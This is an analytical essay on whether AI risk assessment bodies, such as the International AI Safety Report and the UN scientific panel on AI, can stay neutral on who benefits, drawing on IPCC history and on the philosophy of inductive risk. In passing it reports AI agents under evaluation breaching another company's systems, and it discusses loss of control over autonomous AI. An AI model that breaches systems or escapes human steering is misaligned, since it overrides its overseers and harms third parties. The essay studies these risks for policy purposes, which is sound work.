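# Can scientific assessments of AI risk stay neutral on who benefits?

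## The assessment bodies and what they mean by neutral

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge on a question for the ministries and negotiators who have to make decisions about it. Governments have commissioned such reports on nuclear radiation since the 1950s, on the ozone layer and the climate since the 1980s, and on artificial intelligence since 2023. The experts read what others have published and judge how far to trust it, but do little new research themselves.

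Most of these bodies promise to inform policy without prescribing it. The best-known wording is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The two international bodies that now assess AI have adopted parts of this. The promise matters because findings about risk rarely affect everyone equally. Evidence that AI systems could help a novice build a biological weapon affects the companies that sell those systems, countries that hope to buy them cheaply, and people who could be harmed in an attack. Governments that disagree about nearly everything else can still start from the same facts if experts can establish them without addressing who gains, who loses and who decides. Otherwise, unelected experts make some of those decisions in the report itself.

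### Four bodies

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988. Thousands of volunteer scientists write its main reports in cycles of about six years. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of cutting emissions. Governments agree the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. In a paper for a plenary in March 2026, the IPCC (2026) secretariat listed as unclear whether the elected officers of each working group or the whole elected bureau chooses authors from the nominees. Governments also approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read, line by line. The IPCC (2013) commits itself in its governing principles to reports that are "neutral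 with respect to policy". The same sentence leaves considerable room to discuss policy, because it allows that reports may need to deal "objectively" with factors relevant to applying particular policies.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone. The treaty's member governments, called the parties, agreed in 1988 to have panels of experts advise them. A merger in 1990 reduced the panels from four to three, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview*: one on the science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. Every four years a synthesis report combines their main findings. The parties approve the panels' co-chairs, who recruit many of the other authors, but governments do not review the text line by line. The panels are closer to decision-making than the IPCC is. They give the parties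 scientific, technological and financial information for their decisions, though the technology panel's terms of reference bar it from recommending policy.

The International AI Safety Report (here the AI Safety Report) came out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and deep learning pioneer. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task or be adapted to do them. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a writing team of over 30 people and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. No government approves the text. The writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content, Bengio carries final responsibility, and they make no specific policy recommendations.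 However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplies part of the secretariat, and the outside reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report covers. The writers take reviewers' comments on board "where appropriate", so the companies can comment on drafts but not veto them.

The newest of the four is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Its founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from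 a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel's remit excludes military AI. Each year the Panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and it may also issue shorter briefs. The resolution contains no step at which governments approve the wording, but they can share their views with the co-chairs up to twice a year.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs, so Bengio now leads both AI assessments. On 1 July 2026 the UN (2026) released the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven domains, from AI science and economics to human rights, culture and child safety. The report went to governments at a meeting in Geneva a few days later. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the next annual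 report is meant for a second such meeting in New York in May 2027.

### How the IPCC's boundary arose

The IPCC was not neutral at first, because governments also used it in its first two years to discuss how to respond to climate change. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from Malta, asked for a review of the science and recommendations on the possible elements of a climate treaty. The treaty recommendations went to the IPCC's third working group, which was chaired by a US State Department official and dominated by lawyers and negotiators.

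Pearce and Mahony (2023), in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, trace the end of this arrangement to unease among some developing countries. Western scientists dominated climate research, and these countries worried that if one body both assessed the research and shaped the treaty, Western governments might use that dominance to dictate the treaty's terms. India was among the countries that asked for the IPCC to lose its negotiating role, and Pearce and Mahony link the request to a widespread suspicion in India that the IPCC might serve Western diplomacy.

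The attendance figures gave the fear some basis. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, attended the IPCC's first plenary in 1988. By 1990 the number had risen to 48, but the first report was already finished. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who first chaired the IPCC, saw the problem early and told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part.

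In 1990 a special committee of the IPCC named five obstacles to full participation by developing countries: too little information, poor communication, few trained people, institutional difficulties and lack of money. Travel grants and workshops might fix shortages like these. But the committee also recorded that the countries thought guidelines for funding the transfer of clean technology, "as against legal and economic measures", would make for healthier conditions for taking part. They wanted to discuss who would pay, while the group drafting options had started with other topics.

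The treaty talks were formally separated from the IPCC within months. *Thirty years on* (Weinger, 2023), an archival history of the talks, describes the Second World Climate Conference, held in Geneva in the autumn of 1990. Delegates from industrial states mostly discussed unsettled science, while those from developing states discussed poverty, power and development. Many delegates rejected a proposal to hold the negotiations under WMO and UNEP, the IPCC's two parent organizations. On 21 December 1990, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 45/212, which put the talks under its own authority. The resolution created an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee open to every member state, with a voluntary fund to help poorer countries attend. The committee first met in February 1991 and finished the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The IPCC adopted its first set of governing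 principles in March 1991, and its third working group, which had debated responses, moved on to the economic and social dimensions of climate change.

Weinger openly sides with the developing countries. His richest material, hundreds of hours of recordings, covers the committee's own sessions, but he relies more on documents and earlier historians for what delegates wanted in 1990. Other accounts agree on the main point, though some add that developing countries were divided over the IPCC, with many African governments supportive all along and Brazil and Mexico among the most suspicious.

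However, governments drew this boundary, not scientists trying to protect the purity of their findings. A main reason was distributive: countries with little influence in climate science did not want those with more influence to decide who would bear the costs. A defender of neutrality can fairly point out that the separation served the weaker parties, who had asked for it. A critic can reply that it moved the negotiators elsewhere without changing who dominated the science. Pearce and Mahony, writing about later decades, still describe an IPCC in which scientists from the global North predominate.

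The split did not fully separate the negotiations from the IPCC. The negotiators opened their first session with the IPCC's first report as a guide, and when staff needed a structure for the draft convention, the committee pointed them to an IPCC paper on legal and institutional mechanisms. That paper was a product of the mixing of assessment and negotiation that the split was supposed to end. Moving the talks also won developing countries little of what they asked for. Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed an insurance scheme for damage from climate change. Industrial states resisted it, and Weinger notes that funding of that kind took some thirty years to return formally to the agenda.

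The General Assembly followed the 1990 arrangement when Resolution 79/325 created both the UN Panel, to assess AI, and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. Pearce and Mahony had warned against treating the IPCC as a model that others can easily copy, because each such body has to balance scientific detachment against usefulness, and agreement against openness about conflict. The AI version differs in that the rule on co-chairs and the call for geographical balance apply to the Panel's own membership. The objectors of 1990 would have welcomed this, because the answer to Northern dominance is no longer only to move the politics to a separate forum.

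### Four promises in one word

In 2017 the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown examined the IPCC's slogan. They concluded that its middle term, "policy-neutral", is extremely misleading, and that misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image. People who hear "neutral" expect an organisation with no view on whether climate change calls for a response. When they read a report that leaves little doubt that it does, they conclude that the IPCC has broken its own rule. Havstad and Brown want to keep the legitimate part of the term's meaning, so they look for a reading that is defensible as a goal and also fits what the IPCC actually does. They settle on a modest one, in which the IPCC can tell governments that something needs doing and that they have a range of options, but leaves the choice among those options to them. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in *Political Context*, describe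 the IPCC's practice in nearly the same way. They say it argues strongly, on scientific grounds, that climate action is necessary, but stops short of firm political advice.

On that reading, the IPCC favors having a policy but is neutral about which one. That description seems right. "Neutral" has therefore covered more than one promise, and for the AI bodies it helps to distinguish four of them.

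"Neutral" can mean that an assessment does not recommend what governments should do. This is the narrowest of the four meanings and the easiest to check, since a reader can search the text for the word "should". It is also the meaning closest to the wording of the AI mandates, which require the UN Panel to be "non-prescriptive" and the AI Safety Report to make no specific recommendations.

Neutrality can mean that a report does not favour one country, industry or group in its coverage or presentation. The UN Panel's rules on nationality and affiliation aim at this, on the theory that members of a mixed group will catch one another's biases. But in the same resolution, the Assembly also stressed that the Panel's work will help to build AI capacity, and the context makes clear that it mainly had developing countries in mind. The mandate itself therefore has intended beneficiaries, which may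 be entirely proper.

A stricter promise is that the report rests only on evidence and contains no value judgements, meaning views about what is good, fair or tolerable. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal, and many scientists hold it. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they treat it as a regulative ideal, a goal to aim for whether or not anyone fully achieves it. Interviews are weaker evidence of what scientists write than of what they aim for.

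Finally, "neutral" can mean that no outsider with a stake in the result decides what the report contains. This commitment is plainest in the AI Safety Report, whose writers have full discretion over its content. UN Panel members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The IPCC never promised this and could hardly do so, since governments own the process and approve the summaries by consensus.

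A report can meet one of these standards of neutrality and fail another. The second AI Safety Report contains no specific recommendations, its writers controlled the text, and as far as anyone knows nobody outside pressured them. But they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. The second edition therefore serves a defence ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks better than a novelist who believes a company trained its model on her books without paying, because only the ministry's concern still has a section. Bengio sensibly argues that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is worth most there, and that the UN Panel can take up the broader concerns. These are good reasons for narrowing the scope, but doing so was still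 a choice among interests.

At the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report, however, Ressa, speaking as co-chair, called the risks of the present trajectory "too high" and added that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". "Too high" is a value judgement, since someone who put more weight on faster medical progress could read the same evidence and call the risks worth running. These remarks do not breach the mandate, which binds the summary report and does not forbid a co-chair to have opinions. But newspaper readers who learn of the Panel through its press release will not distinguish the co-chair's opinions from the report, so Havstad and Brown's worry about the IPCC's image largely applies here too.

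### The case for separation

The four promises depend on a general claim that experts can keep findings about risk separate from questions of who gains, who loses and who decides. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) give this claim respectable support in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a policy brief from the UN's own university. They argue that separating assessment from regulation preserves scientific credibility and helps policymakers use the findings. Their oldest example is the UN committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly founded in 1955. It evaluates the sources and effects of radiation but leaves standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has kept its authority for close to seventy years, including most of the Cold War, when the leading nuclear powers had strong motives to dispute each other's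 figures.

The example is a good one, but Velasco and colleagues themselves point out its limits. The radiation committee may not take up economic effects, the benefits of a technology or policy options. It stays out of distributive questions partly by avoiding these contentious subjects. The AI bodies can't do the same, because the UN Panel's mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks, and both AI reports discuss what governments and companies might do about them.

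For an assessment of that breadth, the case for separation needs five premises.

1. Assessors can state findings without weighing anyone's interests. For many findings this looks plainly true. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and a regulator and a chatbot salesman ought to arrive at the same 12. It looks less obvious when the evidence is thin. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough before a report treats such help as real, and a mistake in one direction hurts different people from a mistake in the other. A defender will answer that the assessor can report the uncertainty and let others decide.

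2. Assessors can choose topics without favouring anyone. They might do it by covering everything, which is roughly the spirit of the UN Panel's seven domains, or by letting the governments that commission the report set the agenda. Covering everything is hard for 40 people with one summary report a year. Handing over the agenda makes the assessors' hands clean, and it leaves open whether the agenda was even-handed when they got it.

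3. Assessors can add up harms and benefits without taking an ethical view. The best defence is to keep separate accounts, with jobs lost in one country in one column and patients treated in another country in the next, and to let readers do the sum according to their own lights. The difficulty starts when a minister asks whether the total is positive. A single total needs some rule for how much each person's loss counts, and the evidence does not supply the rule.

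4. Assessors can describe options without steering the choice. The standard device is the conditional finding, a statement of the form "if this goal or rule is adopted, this follows". Governments own the "if", and the experts answer only for what comes after it. This is a clean idea and it does a lot of work in the climate reports. Its weak spot is that somebody has to pick which conditions to examine, and an option that nobody examined is hard to choose.

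5. Assessment bodies can keep interested parties from controlling the wording. Disclosure rules, limits on how many authors share an employer, and an independent chair all help. The IPCC is the hard case, because interested parties there have a formal say over every line of the summary. Its defenders can turn this round: when 195 governments with conflicting stakes must all agree, none of them controls the result.

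The first four premises concern the content of an assessment, and the last concerns who writes it. The strong version of the case needs all five, because interests that a body excludes at four stages can still enter at the remaining one. For example, a panel that no government or company could influence would satisfy the fifth premise but might still fail the third, because its members would bring their own views of whose losses matter, possibly without noticing. If all 40 members came from similar universities, none of them would be likely to point this out.

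Many practitioners probably hold a weaker claim instead, that separation need only be good enough for rivals to share one text. A 2025 working paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP describes the IPCC's purpose in similar terms. According to the paper, the IPCC summarises the latest literature, but a core function is also to produce an account of climate knowledge that is both scientifically authoritative and "politically legitimized". The paper acknowledges that the IPCC, though neutral in principle, has symbolic power to make some courses of action look legitimate.

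A critic can test the strong claim by looking for value judgements in the reports. The weaker claim depends on whether the parties who would have judged differently still accept the text as a starting point. If they do, it holds however many value judgements the reports contain. But it can fail even when the text is faultless, if an important party won't use it. India's distrust of the early IPCC was a failure of this sort, and it had more to do with who took part than with anything in the report.

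The UN Panel faced a similar objection before it had published anything. As António Guterres prepared to submit his list of 40 to the Assembly, he said that they had come through an independent review of more than 2,600 candidates. But the Inquirer reported that a US delegate complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The countries that feared capture in 1990 were mostly poor and had little climate science of their own, whereas the United States is home to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

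## Value judgements in deciding when evidence is strong enough

The first premise, that assessors can state findings without weighing anyone's interests, is hardest to defend for claims that the evidence supports but does not settle, such as the claim that an AI model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. If assessors are wrong to state this claim without qualification, developers and their customers face needless restrictions, and if they are wrong to leave it out, the victims of an attack are harmed. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the two errors harm different people or do different amounts of harm.

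### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. He wanted to find a value judgement inside the scientific method itself because he thought the usual case for values in science was weak. That case was that scientists choose their topics and have ordinary human prejudices. Defenders of value-free science could reasonably reply that the choice of topic comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault good scientists try to reduce.

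He argues that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. He concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens or parents.

Rudner took his examples from factory quality control. We want far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. The philosopher Robert Audi judged this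 perhaps the most plausible case anyone had made for the view.

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in a 2000 paper and a 2009 book, and made it harder to escape by applying it to choices that scientists make long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Pathologists have to classify even the borderline slides. Calling them malignant makes it more likely that regulators will restrict the chemical needlessly, and calling them benign makes it more likely that people will fall ill.

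Critics of the argument sometimes miss that Douglas also limited the role values may play. A scientist may demand more evidence before calling a chemical harmless because people will drink water that contains it, but she may not conclude that it is harmless because she would like it to stay on sale. Even this limited role for values conflicts with an older view, which Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces to the 1930s and 1940s. Philosophers of that time separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and held that justification should rest on reason and evidence alone.

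### Two countries and one probability

Some arithmetic shows why this bears on who benefits. Suppose a panel must decide whether to accept a warning. A false alarm costs A, a missed harm costs M, and being right costs nothing. If the probability that the warning is true is p, then accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because the cost arises only when the warning is false. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × M. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

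p > A / (A + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

Two countries could need different levels of evidence to accept a warning that openly released AI models, which anyone can download and modify, will soon let small groups carry out crippling cyberattacks. The first has a great deal to lose from such attacks, and its own companies sell closed models. If it rates the harm from a false alarm (A) at 10 and from a missed threat (M) at 90, it should accept the warning at any probability above 0.10. The second hopes to catch up by building on the open models because it cannot afford to develop its own. A false alarm that led to restrictions would hurt it more, so its A is 60 and its M is 40, and it should accept the warning only at a probability above 0.60.

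Suppose the evidence puts the probability at 0.30. For the first country, accepting has an expected cost of 7 and rejecting one of 27. For the second, accepting costs 42 and rejecting 12. The first country therefore accepts and the second rejects on the same evidence, and neither has made a scientific mistake. A panel that applies one threshold for all its readers will agree with the first country if the threshold is below 0.30 and with the second if it is higher. Pooling the two countries' costs gives a threshold of 0.35, which favours the second country, but pooling assumes that a unit of loss counts the same in both places.

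The figures are invented and the model is crude. It leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. It also assumes that governments act on whatever the panel accepts, which defenders of neutrality have good reason to dispute.

### Reporting the probability instead

If the panel only reports 0.30, each government can apply its own threshold. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities like this and stop accepting or rejecting hypotheses. One hypothesis bears on many decisions, and the harm from wrongly accepting it differs from one decision to the next, so scientists cannot set a single threshold that suits them all. Jeffrey thought that scientists could not do the job Rudner described well and did not need to do it. This looks like the right advice for the two countries.

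Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can just report probabilities. He argued that announcing a probability of 0.30 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.30, which also requires a value judgement. As it stands, this argument is not very convincing, since a person can be 30 per cent confident of something without accepting any further hypothesis about it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner, but repairs his argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. An adviser may privately hold a degree of belief without deciding anything, but she has to communicate it in a form officials can use, and her choice of form affects other people.

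Douglas's rat example raises a separate difficulty, because the probability of cancer depends on how many cancers someone counted. A government that receives this probability can apply its own threshold to it, but not to the borderline slides behind the count.

### The IPCC's scales

Jeffrey's advice has been tried longest at the IPCC, whose authors attach standard terms, called calibrated language, to their findings. Jessica O'Reilly traces how this practice developed in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022). In the first assessment, only the physical scientists used formal terms for uncertainty. The IPCC first attempted a common standard in the third assessment, but each chapter team interpreted it to suit its own literature. For the fourth, each of the three working groups could choose among several approaches. After an outside review in 2010, the IPCC issued the guidance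 that authors used for the fifth and sixth assessments.

Under that guidance, authors first judge how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. They combine these judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence allows a number, they can also state a likelihood, using terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. Here is what the two countries above would learn from each term.

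| IPCC term | Probability | First country (threshold 0.10) | Second country (threshold 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Accept | Accept |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Accept | Accept |
| Likely | 66–100% | Accept | Accept |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Accept | Unclear |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unclear | Reject |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Reject | Reject |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Reject | Reject |

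The scale works as Jeffrey hoped for many readers, but the IPCC's term for a probability of 0.30 is "unlikely". The first country ought to act at 0.30, yet few ministers will spend money on something scientists have called unlikely. The word therefore favours the second country, although the number is neutral between the two. Authors can lessen the problem by printing the number alongside the word.

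It is also unclear what the IPCC's likelihoods mean. Dethier points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that IPCC authors calculate them with two kinds of statistics that treat probability differently. Frequentist methods concern how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions, while Bayesian methods yield a degree of belief in a hypothesis. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis by some method of scoring. If so, a minister cannot simply compare an IPCC likelihood with A / (A + M), because that formula applies to the probability that the warning is true.

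Authors apply a threshold again when they choose what to put at the top of the report. According to O'Reilly, the guidance favours robust evidence, good agreement and fairly high confidence or likelihood for "key findings". A poorly supported finding about a grave danger can stay in a chapter with a low confidence label, where few officials will read it. O'Reilly adds that some research, including Indigenous knowledge and small-scale studies by anthropologists, fits the scales poorly or not at all.

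Elabbar (2023), in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, argues for judging advice by how fairly it distributes knowledge, as well as by how well it protects officials' freedom to decide. This seems an important correction to Jeffrey. A single high standard of evidence, though it looks like equal treatment, is hardest to meet where scientists have done the least research. A poor region with few weather stations will have fewer dangers that qualify as key findings than a richer region, even if it faces just as many. Something similar probably holds for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that adoption rates are likely below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so evidence of how AI affects people there will tend to arrive late.

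### Hedging and deferring

The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 with a different reply. He argued that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable dispute, for example by giving a range instead of a single figure, or by saying that something is possible without saying how probable it is. He thinks a well-hedged finding can be as secure as the many everyday facts we rely on without first asking how bad it would be to be wrong about them.

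The formula partly supports this. A claim with a probability of 0.99 passes the threshold of every reader except one who considers a false alarm more than 99 times as bad as a missed harm, so the differences between the two countries stop mattering. But a claim weakened enough to be that certain loses much of its content. "Open models might enable crippling cyberattacks" is beyond dispute, and it helps neither country decide, because both already knew that the probability was above zero.

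Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects that the hedging defence breaks a "no-passing-the-buck principle", which says that in certain cases scientists ought to offer their scientific judgement instead of retreating to a safer claim. An expert who privately thinks a disaster is fairly probable, but publishes only that nobody can rule it out, avoids responsibility by withholding her judgement from readers. The dispute is still open. MacGillivray (2019) argues that the argument from inductive risk fails for risk assessment and that the value-free ideal stands. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but hold that inquiry still involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

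A third reply accepts inductive risk but tries to hand the value judgements to policymakers. In the "pragmatic-enlightened model" of advice, experts map several courses of action with their consequences, and policymakers pick one. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, uses the IPCC as its test case and describes the aim as deferring final responsibility for the choice from scientists to policymakers. Havstad and Brown (2017) argue in the chapter *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* that advisers cannot defer all the decisions. An assessment contains a vast number of small judgements about which studies to trust, which model to run and how to treat an outlier, and many depend on earlier ones. Officials have neither the time nor the training to make these judgements, and experts have already made them by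 the time officials receive the options.

Most of these judgements probably make little difference to anyone. The objection applies to the few that change a headline figure, and for those the first premise holds only in a weaker form. Assessors can leave most of the weighing of interests to their readers by publishing a credible probability. If they don't have one, they weigh those interests themselves through their choice of words, whether or not they mean to.

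### Three climate cases

In the UN climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. For the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, a team of authors tried to help by drawing a diagram that became known as the burning embers. Each bar represents a type of concern, such as threatened ecosystems or extreme weather, and shades from white through yellow to red as the world warms. The authors blurred the colours to show uncertainty, and meant governments to decide for themselves where danger began.

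A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Others thought the diagram far too cautious about when dangerous effects might begin. At the next assessment, a US reviewer found the chapter close to "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the proposed limit of 2°C. These complaints show only that the reviewers had different thresholds, and criticism from both sides is not evidence that the authors got it about right. Each bar in the diagram has to turn red somewhere, and blurring the transition cannot put that point where both the US and German reviewers would want it.

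The IPCC's fourth assessment, in 2007, shows how a hedged estimate can mislead. The panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future rapid acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because it did not think the science could support an estimate, and it noted the omission. These choices were defensible, but the top of the range in the 2001 assessment had been 88 centimetres, so a hurried reader could easily think that the danger had shrunk. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that such omissions served policymakers badly, because people who plan coastal defences need to know about severe outcomes even when they are improbable.

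O'Reilly's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme notes that levees for the middle of the range are very different from levees for the top. A Dutch water authority could commission its own study of the ice sheets, but a small island state probably relied more on the summary, so the omission harmed it more. In later guidance, the IPCC told authors to report the full range of outcomes, including the extremes that matter for managing risk. This improvement came from treating readers' needs as relevant to what counts as a good finding.

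In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues reviewed a range of IPCC projections and argued that IPCC authors tend to "err on the side of least drama". They blamed the way scientists work together, including habits of restraint and the search for consensus. Their evidence is suggestive, but they chose the cases themselves, and some IPCC errors have overstated the danger. In the 2007 assessment, for example, IPCC authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was badly wrong.

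The reactions to these two mistakes may explain some of the caution. The glacier error helped bring on the outside review of 2010, while the sea-level omission brought mostly critical articles. Scientists risk their own reputations when they raise a false alarm, but the people hurt by a missed harm live on distant coasts. Authors who felt only the risk to their reputations would have a threshold close to 1, and they could sincerely believe that they were just being rigorous.

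### How the AI bodies word their uncertainty

For the gravest AI risks, assessors have little basis for the probabilities that Jeffrey's scheme requires. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed the available methods, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, and found that methods for putting probabilities on catastrophic scenarios are limited. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into component failures, estimate the probability of each and combine them, because they can list in advance most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can make such a list for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for improving the methods, so better estimates may become possible.

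Governments must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to act, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They warn that early action can entrench measures that do not work and that delay can leave society exposed. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its July report, it warned that clear evidence may come too late to be useful. This warning leaves out the risk of acting too early, and a country that hopes to build on open models would have worded it differently.

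In its July findings, the Panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," as quoted by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. Bengio likewise said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Both statements are hedged in Betz's manner and very hard to dispute. So is "no one has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe," but most readers would find that reassuring. Choosing between true sentences like these means deciding whether developers must prove that their systems are safe or the people who fear those systems must prove that they are dangerous.

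The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did better in September in its first thematic brief, written after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering an autonomous AI system, keeping it within limits or shutting it down. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This keeps readers from concluding that one incident means disaster is coming, or that there is no problem because the Panel did not forecast one.

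This even-handedness has a drawback. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains on its web page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that it gives no estimate of probability or timing. The country with a threshold of 0.10 and the country with a threshold of 0.60 must each supply their own estimate, and each will be tempted to choose a convenient one. Frisch's complaint about passing the buck therefore has some force. It would have more if the Panel's 40 members were withholding an agreed estimate, but given the state of the methods, a figure might have been falsely precise.

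Very large stakes make the silence harder to interpret. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting falls to about 0.0001, and no existing method can tell whether the risk of losing control is above or below that. A government that sees the stakes this way may act on "we cannot rule it out" alone, while one with ordinary stakes will learn nothing from the phrase. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) discusses the same difficulty in climate economics, where Martin Weitzman and others argued that avoiding catastrophe should shape the whole analysis.

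The press release is also less restrained than its own description of the brief. It contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no indication of how confident the Panel is. At the launch event, some members tried to calm the discussion. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. This is sensible advice, but someone must still decide when a claim has enough support to count as known, and an executive at an AI company may want more evidence than someone who expects to be harmed.

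## Choosing which risks to assess

Assessors choose which risks to include in a report before anyone judges whether the evidence for them is strong enough. The second premise in the case for separation is that assessors can make this choice without favouring anyone. The AI Safety Report allows a fairly direct test of this premise, because Bengio chaired three editions between May 2024 and February 2026, and their tables of contents differ.

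### Three editions and their contents

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from many people and firms using AI at once rather than from a fault in one model. This interim edition had six sections on systemic risks, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) expanded all of them. Of those six, Bengio and colleagues kept only the section on labour in 2026, and they added one on human autonomy. They also dropped the section on bias, which earlier editions had placed under malfunctions. The table gives the approximate length of the main sections in pages.

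| Section | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Gap between countries in AI research | 1 | 4 | None |
| Market concentration | 1 | 5 | None |
| Environment | 1 | 11 | None |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | None |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | None |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | None |
| Human autonomy | None | None | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 2 | 9 | 7 |
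| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |

These lengths are rough because the layouts differ. The six sections dropped after January 2025 had filled about 38 pages, but the sections on frontier risks (cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control) stayed the same length or shrank. Narrowing the scope mostly made the report shorter, and the conclusion now starts on page 146 instead of page 214.

A footnote in the 2026 report lists some of the dropped subjects, but not the research gap between countries or market concentration. The list is introduced with "such as", so it was not presented as complete, and nothing suggests an intent to hide anything. Still, these two subjects bear most directly on who gains from AI and who decides about it.

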